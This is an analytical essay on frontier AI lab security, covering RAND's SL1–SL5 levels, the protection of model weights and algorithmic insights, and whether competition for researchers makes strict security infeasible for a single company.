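# Competition for AI talent as an argument against strict lab security

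## What AI companies are told to protect, and how well they do

AI security means protecting advanced AI models, and the knowledge that goes into them, from theft and sabotage. The companies with the most to lose are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Since 2024, think tanks, researchers and former staff have urged these companies to guard their work about as closely as governments guard military secrets. One objection is that AI researchers are scarce and change jobs easily, so a company that adopted such strict security alone would lose them to rivals with looser rules. The strength of this "talent argument" depends partly on how much stricter the proposed security is than what companies already do, and partly on what they would be protecting.

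### Weights and insights

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well on the training data. The final numbers hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the think tank RAND's first large study of the subject, focuses on this file because it condenses all the expensive inputs: computing power, data and improvements in method. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a frontier model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

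A thief avoids those costs but needs hardware to run the model, at a cost that RAND researchers estimated in 2024 at under half a cent for about 750 words of output. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Developers train many of a model's safety restrictions into the weights, and someone who has the file can remove them and pass the result on. By RAND's count in 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

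The theft that most worries security specialists would happen in the near future. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on the race to build human-level AI, that the worst time to lose a model's weights would be just after the model became able to do AI research by itself, because a country that had been far behind could then run thousands of copies of the stolen model and catch up. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same situation. Its main use case is a company close to fully automating its own research.

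The other asset is algorithmic insights, the techniques behind better models, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning data or a more efficient training recipe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, reports that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Developers have meanwhile raised the computing power they spend on training about fivefold a year, so effective computing power grows about fifteenfold annually. A thief who takes the insights gets the threefold gain without buying any chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets American companies would build up on the way to human-level AI could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power to a rival.

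A stolen weight file is useful immediately to anyone who can afford to run it, but it is only one model and it becomes outdated. A stolen insight is useful only to a thief with chips, data and engineers, but it improves every model that thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. A competitor that had obtained the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but every model it built later would have been easier to use and steer.

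Frontier weights fill terabytes and can stay on a small number of guarded servers, where defenders can watch for or block a large outgoing transfer. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are small. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 RAND study remarked that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture under today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The 20 experts RAND consulted ranked human sources as their top concern, above hacking. They also rated former employees as a risk that even the least capable attackers could exploit. This complicates the talent argument against strict security, because if strict rules did drive researchers out, each one would take insights with them.

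Opinions differ on which asset companies should protect first. RAND's researchers began with weights in 2024 because weights are easier to defend. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4 would do China little good, and that the companies needed top-grade protection for their methods years before they needed it for their weights. He believed such protection was possible, since perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the working details of a given breakthrough. He also pointed out that quantitative trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think completely isolating insights is extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible.

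A company can put model weights behind guarded interfaces and leave much of a researcher's day alone. To protect insights, it must restrict conversations, documents and movements, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity there. They also point out that a company may reasonably choose different levels of security for the two, such as strong protection for weights and ordinary good practice for insights. The talent argument may therefore work against strict security for insights but do little against strict security for weights.

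### Five levels of security

AI companies and their critics now use the same security scale, which comes from RAND's 2024 study. RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. The 2026 study applies this scale to insights.

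| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million |
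| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

State-grade security means SL4 or SL5, which differ more than their numbers suggest. Major powers routinely carry out attacks of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. RAND's researchers judge that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations of that size a year, and they cite a *Washington Post* report that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. SL5 is meant to stop the few attacks that a state cares about most. Its definition is therefore weaker: a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, but for SL5 it is enough that somebody could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND's researchers wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" because parts of the necessary technology did not exist,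 and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to get there.

SL3 is the first security level that covers attacks by employees. The attackers it considers range from famous criminal groups to a single senior researcher with a grudge, who has a valid login but little money and little or no hacking skill. A company that wants protection from its own staff therefore has to start monitoring and restricting them at SL3, well before the levels that address foreign intelligence services.

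The scale summarises expert judgement. For the 2024 study, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them working at frontier companies, and reviewed known attacks. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and roughly on SL3, but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures that would most harm productivity and culture were the most disputed. Either extreme view, if correct, would weaken the case for asking researchers to live under rules designed to stop states, because lighter rules would be enough or because even strict ones would fail. Most published recommendations assume that the truth lies in between.

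### The warnings and their evidence

Aschenbrenner gave the best-known warning, in June 2024. He wrote that the leading American companies treated security as an afterthought, that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no vetting, and that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He cited Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected of the companies, but which had rated itself 0 on its own published scale of security levels from 0 to 4. He also cited the US Attorney General's announcement that a Chinese national had been arrested for stealing AI code from Google, and quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed China was downloading the research of every American laboratory nightly.

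Other parts of Aschenbrenner's account rest on unnamed sources. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority. His description of loose talk at San Francisco parties rests only on his own experience, which is some evidence because he had worked at one of the companies. His two-year window closed in mid-2026, and no public record shows whether the leak happened. The lack of a record is weak evidence either way because, as RAND's researchers observe, state-backed intruders mostly go undiscovered for years.

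Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy, relied more heavily on anonymous accounts. In March 2024 it published an action plan commissioned by the US State Department. It had spoken with more than 200 people, including employees of frontier developers, and reported that many technical staff privately thought their employers' defences too weak to withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. In a second report, in April 2025, Gladstone argued that existing AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage, and much of the detail again came from unnamed insiders. People bound by confidentiality agreements have good reason to stay anonymous, and similar accounts from many of them are some evidence. But a reader cannot tell which company a story concerns, how old it is, or whether the company has since fixed the fault.

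Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told the news site VentureBeat in December 2023 that he spent almost half of his time thinking about protecting the weight file. His remark shows how seriously one company took the threat, but it is not an admission that the defences were poor. RAND's researchers thanked Clinton among other experts in 2024, and the SL5 standard lists him as a contributor, by then as deputy security chief.

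Readings of company policies are the best supported, because anyone can check them against the documents. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo compared what two developers had promised. Google DeepMind planned SL2, a level that does not cover crime syndicates or insiders, for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI, by Nevo's reading, had committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 10 percent on whether every risk threshold came with a measurable target for containing the model. It found only a vague estimate of the resources Anthropic would devote to containment.

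All of these assessments are out of date, because companies have since rewritten their policies. They also grade only what companies promise. A company's real defences may be better than those it commits to in public, particularly if its lawyers expect someone to hold it to the text.

### Who is asking for state-grade protection

RAND's two studies stop short of demanding SL5, though people often cite them as if they did. In 2024 RAND's researchers urged companies to start investing well beyond the default path, but said the levels alone do not determine how much security anyone needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their 2026 framework descriptive. They set out what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker and leave the company to decide whether the insight is worth the effort. They advise anyone who might eventually need the top levels to plan now for work that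 takes a long time, such as buildings, staff vetting and supply chains.

In his 2025 essay, Sella Nevo, a co-author of both RAND studies, did recommend a national programme, led by the White House over two to three years, to develop the technology for SL5 and eventually build highly secure, government-owned data centres. The centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wanted the country to have the option of SL5 but did not ask companies to operate at that level straight away, and he argued that having the option would slow nobody down. He thought the market would not supply it because a company bears only a fraction of the damage from a theft, and one that invested heavily while its competitors did not would be at a disadvantage.

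The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the same idea into engineering requirements. Its technical track has about 100 members, including government specialists and security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the group's standard in March 2026, concentrating on measures that take years to prepare. They acknowledge large gaps in it, and leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the state's legal powers.

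Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that companies need government help. Aschenbrenner quoted his unnamed expert as saying that only something close to a government project would bring the chance of a successful theft down to single digits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes international institutions, would have companies turn to their country's intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. They may all be right, but the case comes from a fairly small group of people who have learned from one another, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Nevo contributed to both RAND studies and wrote the Institute for Progress essay, the task force took its target from RAND's scale, and three of the experts named in RAND's 2024 acknowledgements (Clinton, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables,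 formerly of Google Cloud) also worked on the standard.

### Where the developers say they stand

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its baseline is a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In wording that the December 2025 assessors quote, Anthropic says these should stop most attackers, including hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that target many organisations without singling Anthropic out. The standard does not cover states that do single it out. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) records that in May 2025 the company also excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the standard's scope. On RAND's scale, ASL-3 roughly matches SL3, except that it does not cover skilled insiders, and it falls clearly short of SL4.

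The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July keeps those protections as the company's own commitment. In a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design novel biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone. It had previously promised to hold back its models until it had the safeguards they called for. According to a review of the change by GovAI, an AI policy research institute, Anthropic now thinks some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

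Anthropic's position resembles the talent argument but does not mention researchers leaving. In explaining the change, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will set the standard and the careful ones will lose the means to do safety research. Anthropic has explained its reasons for not adopting SL4 by itself more openly than any other company, and its case rests on delay and lost position. The claim that strict security would also drive staff away needs separate evidence.

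Anthropic offers goals that it grades itself on, rather than a promise. One goal is to carry out ambitious research projects on protection from the world's best-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), it had chosen and begun two of them by April. Another goal is to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by staff. Anthropic redacted parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge how far the work has come.

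On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to give researchers time to develop new protections (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety and security had not progressed enough by January. So a frontier developer will sometimes delay a model for security without waiting for its rivals. The delay does not test the talent argument, because a six-week pause does not change the rules researchers work under.

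The other developers' published positions are less detailed. Nevo's 2025 reading of Google DeepMind and OpenAI predates the models they sell today and records what they were willing to promise then. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI stated in August 2025 that its security was enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, which amounts to SL3 at most on RAND's scale. None of these developers claimed SL4 in these statements.

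The most recent industry-wide estimate comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels, and could probably begin on level 3 now while still looking like ordinary companies. They expect the measures at levels 4 and 5 to reshape how an organisation operates. A typical developer's security in 2026 is therefore at least one full level below what the critics want, and that level is where the rules start to cover researchers' travel, publications and private contacts.

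## The talent argument, premise by premise

The researchers who would have to live under SL4 rules are people whom rival companies would like to hire. The talent argument has four premises:

1. Strict security makes researchers' work or lives noticeably worse.
2. They mind enough to leave.
3. Rivals with laxer rules can hire them.
4. Losing them costs the company more than it gains from the extra security.

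The conclusion is that no company can impose strict security alone.

All four premises have to hold for the same people. If the staff who hate the rules are people no rival wants, or people the company can easily replace, the argument fails even though each premise is true of somebody. The argument is strongest for senior researchers who know the most valuable methods, since strict rules would probably restrict them the most and rivals would pay the most for them.

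### Who makes the argument

The clearest statement of the argument is second-hand. In March 2022 Jide, a user of the online Effective Altruism Forum, had heard that strong information security might make it harder to hire top AI researchers, and asked whether this was accurate. Jide did not name anyone who held the view. As Jide reconstructed the reasoning, AI research is a seller's market and security is inconvenient, so some employees might refuse to comply and "just take their talent elsewhere". This covers the first three premises but not the fourth, that the loss would outweigh the gain.

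Jide's question was for Nova DasSarma, then the lead systems architect at Anthropic and responsible for its computer security. In an interview recorded five days later for the 80,000 Hours podcast, DasSarma described a trade-off between security and usability. She said that the more a company tries to defend against, the harder it is for its people to work quickly and collaborate.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, the second of the Gladstone reports, come closer to the talent argument. They recommend moving sensitive research to new sites far from cities to make it harder for spies to eavesdrop. They concede that some researchers used to life in San Francisco might not want to join a remote project under close surveillance by security agencies. But they are discussing recruitment to a government-backed project, and declining to join such a project is different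 from leaving a company.

Most people who explain why companies hold back on security cite lost speed. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what AI companies do about safety, argues that SL5 would be a heavy burden, mainly because it would slow development, and that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. The objection Aschenbrenner answers in *Situational Awareness* is also about lost speed. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably knew how exposed they were but feared that better security would make them fall behind and lose their "chance at glory", though he said this was a guess and he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

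In clauses that AI Lab Watch collected from the companies' own policies, OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to relax their safeguards if another developer went ahead without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind made its adoption of safeguards depend partly on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. These clauses concern risk and competition and do not mention staff.

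Executives may well make the talent argument in private. They have some reason to keep it out of public documents, because admitting that a company cannot enforce rules on its researchers would show those researchers how much bargaining power they have. So the lack of a first-hand statement is only weak evidence that nobody believes the argument. It does mean the argument has to be assessed without a company's own account of which researchers it expects to lose, or how many.

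### Slower work and a smaller hiring pool

The complaint that security slows research is separate from the talent argument, because it can be true even when nobody resigns. Researchers get less done if they must wait for approval before each experiment or may not discuss an idea with the team next door. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a company that security slows by 10 percent. He accepts that this could hurt it against its competitors, but argues that a country is better off progressing at 90 percent speed and keeping that progress as a lead over its rivals than having no lead because everything has been stolen. He also expects an eventual government crackdown, and thinks companies that tighten security gradually will lose less time than those that have to do it all at once.

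Better software would help with the slowness of secure work, but it would not win over a researcher who objects to reporting a new relationship to the security office. Harris and Harris want the government to support, and perhaps subsidise, software that makes highly secure research less disruptive, and they think usable prototypes could exist within a year.

Another argument is that strict vetting would exclude some people who would have accepted the rules, many of them foreign. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* warns that background checks might be impossible to complete for a large fraction of the people a government AI project would want. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, but argues that companies can match their checks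 to the risk and still compete for such people. The vetting problem differs from the talent argument, in which researchers turn down the employer. Higher pay might attract those researchers, but it would not help the ones the employer turns away.

### How the premises hold up

The premise that strict security makes work worse is the least disputed, provided that "strict" means SL4 or SL5. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the measures at those levels were justified, but those who wanted strong security did not generally deny that the harm to productivity, collaboration and culture was large. As an example of the strictest end, DasSarma described the secure facilities where the US military develops software. Staff pass through a metal detector, bring in no devices of their own and never take code out, and the people who build the facility have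 to copy in all the documentation and software that developers normally fetch from the internet.

Researchers can dislike strict security rules without leaving over them. Harris and Harris write that intensive vetting, monitoring of communications and inspection of personal phones "slow down research and frustrate researchers". Yet they suspect that many of the best would accept all of it, because those researchers see their work as a calling and would not want to be left behind. This is a good reply if the strict employer is the only place where the most important work happens, as a national project might be. It is much weaker for one company among several, because researchers can pursue the same calling at a rival with looser security.

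Some researchers would welcome stricter rules. According to Harris and Harris, executives at some leading companies shut down calls for better security from their own researchers, and one researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. These accounts are anonymous and do not show how common the view is. But better security would give researchers who hold it a reason to stay, and a company that ignored their concerns might lose them.

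Rivals can clearly hire each other's researchers. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) doubted that money explained either move, since Shazeer was probably very rich already and Jumper did not seem to be driven by pay. A few weeks later, as Axios reported in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded. She said the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job, and within days a news report said she was rejoining OpenAI. Top researchers can clearly change employers quickly and for many reasons, but none of these cases is evidence that security rules are one of them.

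The premise about rivals could fail if the security rules made it harder for researchers to leave. Aschenbrenner's list of what state-grade security would require includes "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", though he does not explain whether he means leaving the job, the site or the country. A company that could stop its researchers from quitting would lose fewer of them to rivals. But candidates would know about the restriction in advance, so the company would lose some people at recruitment instead.

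The last premise compares the harm from losing people and the insights they carry with the benefit of preventing thefts, and nobody has measured either. If strict rules drove out many of the researchers who knew the most, the company could end up with better-guarded servers but fewer secrets. As Nevo pointed out, a company bears only a fraction of the damage from a theft, so the premise can hold for the company even if it is false for the country. AI Lab Watch mentions one possible private benefit of strict security, that a highly secure company might become the US government's preferred partner. It also notes that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is, which makes it harder to get credit for the effort.

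### "Cannot" and "alone"

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that strict security would leave a company worse off if it acted alone, and companies can survive that. To show that a company cannot adopt strict security alone, the losses would have to be so large that it could no longer compete at the frontier, and no pay or other compensation it could afford would prevent them.

The weak form of the argument is that strict security makes it harder for a company to hire and keep staff. The company may have to raise salaries, accept some resignations or take longer to fill posts. Economists call the extra pay that makes up for a worse working condition a compensating differential, and anyone who grants that the rules are unpleasant should expect one. The important question is how large it would be. If only dozens of people at a company know the working details of a given breakthrough,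 as Aschenbrenner believes, losing very few of them could badly hurt the company, but it would also have very few to compensate. So even if strict security makes hiring and retention harder, it doesn't follow that no company can afford it.

The talent argument depends on there being a laxer rival for staff to join. It therefore supports the claim that no company can adopt strict security alone, but gives no direct support to the claim that no company could have strict security at all. The broader claim would need evidence that staff would leave for somewhere else, such as universities, foreign companies or start-ups not covered by security rules, or would give up the work altogether. Without that evidence, the talent argument is a reason to bind every company to the same rules.

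### Two identical companies

A thought experiment separates these possibilities. Suppose two frontier developers, North and South, are identical in every respect, including pay, computing power, models, leadership and location. North then moves to SL4, with the necessary buildings and systems already in place, while South stays at about SL3. Under the SL4 measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, a researcher at North must now follow strict rules on foreign travel, report relationships, submit to publication reviews and be screened when leaving the secure workspace. The researcher can work remotely only from approved fixed locations and cannot use AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. South offers the same job without these restrictions.

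Let *c* be the extra money a researcher would need to feel no worse off under North's rules, *v* the value he or she places on working somewhere that is hard to rob, and *k* the cost of moving, including unvested shares, an unfinished project and familiar colleagues. If South will make an offer, the researcher leaves when

*c* > *v* + *k*

In an invented example, a researcher at North would want $200,000 to put up with the rules, values the security at $50,000 and would forfeit $400,000 in shares by leaving. Leaving would gain them the equivalent of $150,000 but lose them $400,000, so they stay. Once the shares have vested and the only loss is $100,000 for the nuisance of moving, they leave. The researchers most likely to leave are therefore those who travel or publish a lot and have little tying them to North. A few people at South who value security highly and don't much mind the rules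 may move to North. North's net loss is the difference between the two flows, weighted by how much each person knows.

Suppose instead that a year passes and nobody has moved. Which premise has failed depends on what else happened at North:

| What happened at North | What it means for the argument |
|---|---|
| Staff hardly noticed the rules | Strict security did not make their work or lives noticeably worse |
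| Staff complained but stayed, without extra pay | They did not mind enough to leave |
| Staff applied to South and got no offers | The laxer rival could not, or would not, hire them |
| Staff stayed because North paid them more | The strong form fails, and the raise measures the weak form |

The premise about costs matters only if people do leave. North could lose thirty researchers and still be better off if SL4 stopped a theft that would have done it more harm. Its managers would find this hard to see, because they would know who had resigned but not which thefts SL4 had prevented. Even honest managers would therefore probably tend to overestimate the harm from strict security.

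The two companies also would not stay identical for long. If SL4 slows North by 10 percent, South gradually pulls ahead, and ambitious researchers may leave North for the company in the lead, including some who never minded the rules. A count of resignations after two years would include both these people and those who left because of the rules. Departures in the first few months, before North had fallen noticeably behind, would better measure how much researchers mind strict security itself.

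## What strict security asks of researchers

The talent argument rests on the premise that strict security makes researchers' work or lives noticeably worse. Whether it does depends on the particular rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the measures for each security level and explain each one in an appendix, in enough detail to check the premise rule by rule. The lists are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also follows every rule from the levels below.

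### Where the burden starts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard SL1 and SL2 as ordinary good practice with minimal burden. They expect the constraints to become noticeable at SL3, and SL4 and SL5 to reshape the whole organisation. They write that security-conscious companies in defence contracting and other regulated industries already maintain measures like those at SL3. So plenty of engineers outside AI work under similar rules.

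These are the judgements of security specialists. The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten in person and ten in writing, and interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants rated how feasible each attack was and how well the defences would work. RAND classed four of the 20 as experts in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human spying, three in hardware security and only one in AI research. The team did not survey researchers about the rules or measure how much any rule slows their work.

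The expert group included only one AI researcher, but this matters little for the finding that even experts who wanted strong protection conceded that it would be a heavy burden. Security specialists have a professional reason to play down that burden, so their concession is fairly good evidence. The talent argument, however, also depends on which rules researchers would mind most, and this group can't show that.

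### Slower tools

At SL2 the company approves browser extensions and manages the phones and laptops that connect to its research systems, as many employers do. At SL3 it bans personal devices and USB drives from AI research, limits screenshots, and restricts web access on research machines to approved sites. Someone also has to review each outside software package before it is used in training or deployment. AI researchers rely heavily on open-source code that changes quickly, so this review probably delays them more than the other rules do.

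At SL4 the company takes the production systems that run its most sensitive methods off the internet. It removes Wi-Fi from buildings where staff work with research insights, and people leave their phones and smartwatches outside certain rooms. Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. At SL5 the most sensitive methods run only on formally verified systems software, which engineers have mathematically proved to behave as specified. RAND's example is seL4, a very small operating-system core. Most machine-learning tools run on ordinary operating systems, so a company would have to rebuild a lot of software before its researchers could work this way.

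These delays make the work slower and more annoying, but they don't affect researchers' lives outside work. A company can reduce many of them by hiring more reviewers or keeping approved copies of common packages.

### Coding assistants

Under SL4, developers who handle sensitive insights may not use outside AI coding assistants, but they may use a model that runs on their employer's own machines. A ban on all assistants would halt much of the work at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code.

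Unlike most employers, frontier developers make their own coding models. A researcher at the company with the best model would hardly notice the ban on outside models, but at a company with a weaker one, the same researcher would feel the lack of the best model on the market every day. The rule therefore burdens researchers most at companies that are already behind, which probably also find it hardest to keep staff.

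In-house models solve only part of the problem. A coding assistant is most useful when it can read the whole codebase, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a tool with that much access might show people secrets they aren't authorized to see. A company that keeps its teams' information separate would probably need to limit each assistant to one team's material. An assistant on an isolated network also can't look things up online or download a missing package.

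Thiergart and colleagues try to preserve some research speed in their draft SL5 standard. They would let AI models write and run research experiments in confined environments on the company's isolated network, without a full human review of the code. In the smaller enclaves that hold the weights, they would ban interactive coding and require staff to test and cryptographically sign every program before it ran. A researcher at SL5 could try out ideas quickly as long as the experiment did not need direct access to the weights.

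Researchers who use an in-house assistant could also face more surveillance. Just Security recommends that AI companies log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a model can produce legally controlled information on demand. For someone who works with an assistant all day, that log would record most of their thinking.

As AI takes over more of the coding, researchers will spend more time choosing what to try and interpreting results. Both tasks require knowing what other teams have found, so limits on sharing knowledge may come to hurt researchers more than the ban on outside assistants does.

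### Less to know, fewer people to ask

Compartmentalization is the central principle in the RAND study, and researchers would face it earlier than most other restrictions. At SL2 it is informal. Managers share sensitive results only with teams that need them, and anyone who wants to share results more widely has to justify doing so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider even this a real departure from the open culture of many organisations.

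At SL3 the company gives each compartment a meaningless codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement, and it monitors what passes between compartments. At SL4 each compartment has separate encryption keys, and each copy of critical data carries a hidden marker that identifies the person or team who received it. The company may also set "canary traps" by circulating slightly altered versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with changed settings, so that a leaked copy shows who leaked it. A researcher who unknowingly received an altered version could waste time on a recipe that works less well than the real one.

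At SL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them or a closely related set. Moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. The RAND team calls this particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Compartmentalization could also hold back careers, since someone who has seen only one part of the process for two years has learned less than a peer at a more open company.

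### Private life

At SL3, the company checks the backgrounds of new staff in sensitive roles, uses software that learns each person's normal behaviour and flags deviations, and randomly checks desks and devices. Apart from the background check, all of this concerns what people do at work.

SL4 goes further. A security team looks for warning signs by combining building-entry logs, trips to risky places, unusual meetings and the content of communications. Staff with access to insights need approval for international travel, and guards may search their bags and clothing when they leave secure areas. They can connect remotely only from approved office locations, so they effectively can't do sensitive work from home. People in highly privileged roles must take holidays so that their stand-ins may notice anything irregular.

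Some of these rules are narrower than their names suggest. Only staff with the most sensitive insights have to report relationships, and they only have to report ones that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. The company reviews papers and social media posts when they might touch on sensitive research. Much of this would not apply to researchers doing unclassified work.

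At SL5 the company bans remote work on insights, and staff may not discuss them outside approved areas, even in private conversation. The company can forbid travel to some destinations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also present living on or next to the site as a possible requirement.

Thiergart and colleagues also aim at SL5, but with somewhat different rules. They sort every job into five tiers by how much access it gives. People in the third tier report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, people in the fourth also notify the company of their travel, and people in the fifth also accept restrictions after they leave. Notifying an employer about a trip is a much smaller imposition than asking permission. Since the two groups of specialists propose noticeably different burdens for SL5, a company that designed its rules with its staff in mind could probably choose a lighter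 version and still reach that level.

### One week at three levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalization with a fictional Dr. Chen, who helps decide what data her company should train on and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different data. Monday in the table comes from their scenario. The other days are invented to illustrate their remaining rules for a researcher with access to the most sensitive insights.

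| | SL2 | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: Chen has a question about the recipe | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary | A researcher on the other team writes a summary without the secret details, and the system logs its transfer | She does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people deliver it on a drive |
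| Tuesday: she wants a new open-source package | She installs it on her encrypted work laptop | She tries it in a separate environment and waits for a review before using it in training | She waits for staff to bring it into an isolated network |
| Wednesday: she would like to work from home | She logs in on a managed device | She logs in on a company laptop that limits screenshots | She goes to the secure site |
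| Thursday: she writes code with an AI assistant | She uses an assistant the company allows | She uses one from the approved list | She uses an in-house model |
| Friday: she has dinner with a friend from a rival | She remembers her security training | She also remembers a separate confidentiality agreement for her compartment | Guards search her bag on the way out, and she may have to report the friendship |
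| Weekend: she plans a trip abroad | She books it | She books it | She asks for a security review and senior approval, and the company may refuse |

At SL2, Chen hardly notices the rules. She doesn't get the full recipe, but she doesn't need it. At SL3, she waits more, and a colleague spends part of Monday writing a summary for her. These delays add up across a company, but the rules don't affect her evenings or holidays.

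SL5 would change every day of a researcher's working week, and faster approvals would not let her take a trip abroad or work from home. Much of the change would already come at SL4, where she would need approval for international travel, work from approved offices and go through exit searches. So the premise that strict security makes researchers' lives worse is weak at SL3 and strong from SL4 upwards, at least for people with access to sensitive insights.

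### Why guarding weights is easier to live with

Most of the personal rules in Chen's week exist because she knows secrets that she can't leave at work. Nobody needs to take model weights home. From SL2 onwards, RAND's 2024 scheme has a company keep weights on servers and never on laptops, so its strictest rules only need to apply to people with direct access to the weights.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota for a government AI project. Nevo replied in AI Frontiers in 2025 that SL5 would not require the whole organisation to work in a secure facility, because most work at AI companies needs no direct access to the weights of the full frontier model. He accepted that most people would dislike the isolation, but expected it to affect only small groups working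 directly on such models.

Those groups might not be so small under the later draft standard. Thiergart and colleagues describe a network for developing models, with small enclaves inside it for the weights. They would cut the whole network off from the outside world and allow access only from hardened rooms, which would contain no wireless devices and normally have no windows. At least two authorized people would have to be present at all times, and only staff in the top vetting tier could enter without an escort. If ordinary research took place on that network, most researchers would spend their working days in these rooms.

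The difference comes mainly from what each plan protects. Nevo was talking about weights, while the draft standard also covers research and software that could help a rival build a similar model. Thiergart and colleagues would let a company adopt a different set of building rules if it worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys. Nevo's answer therefore works only for a company that gives top protection to its weights but not to its methods.

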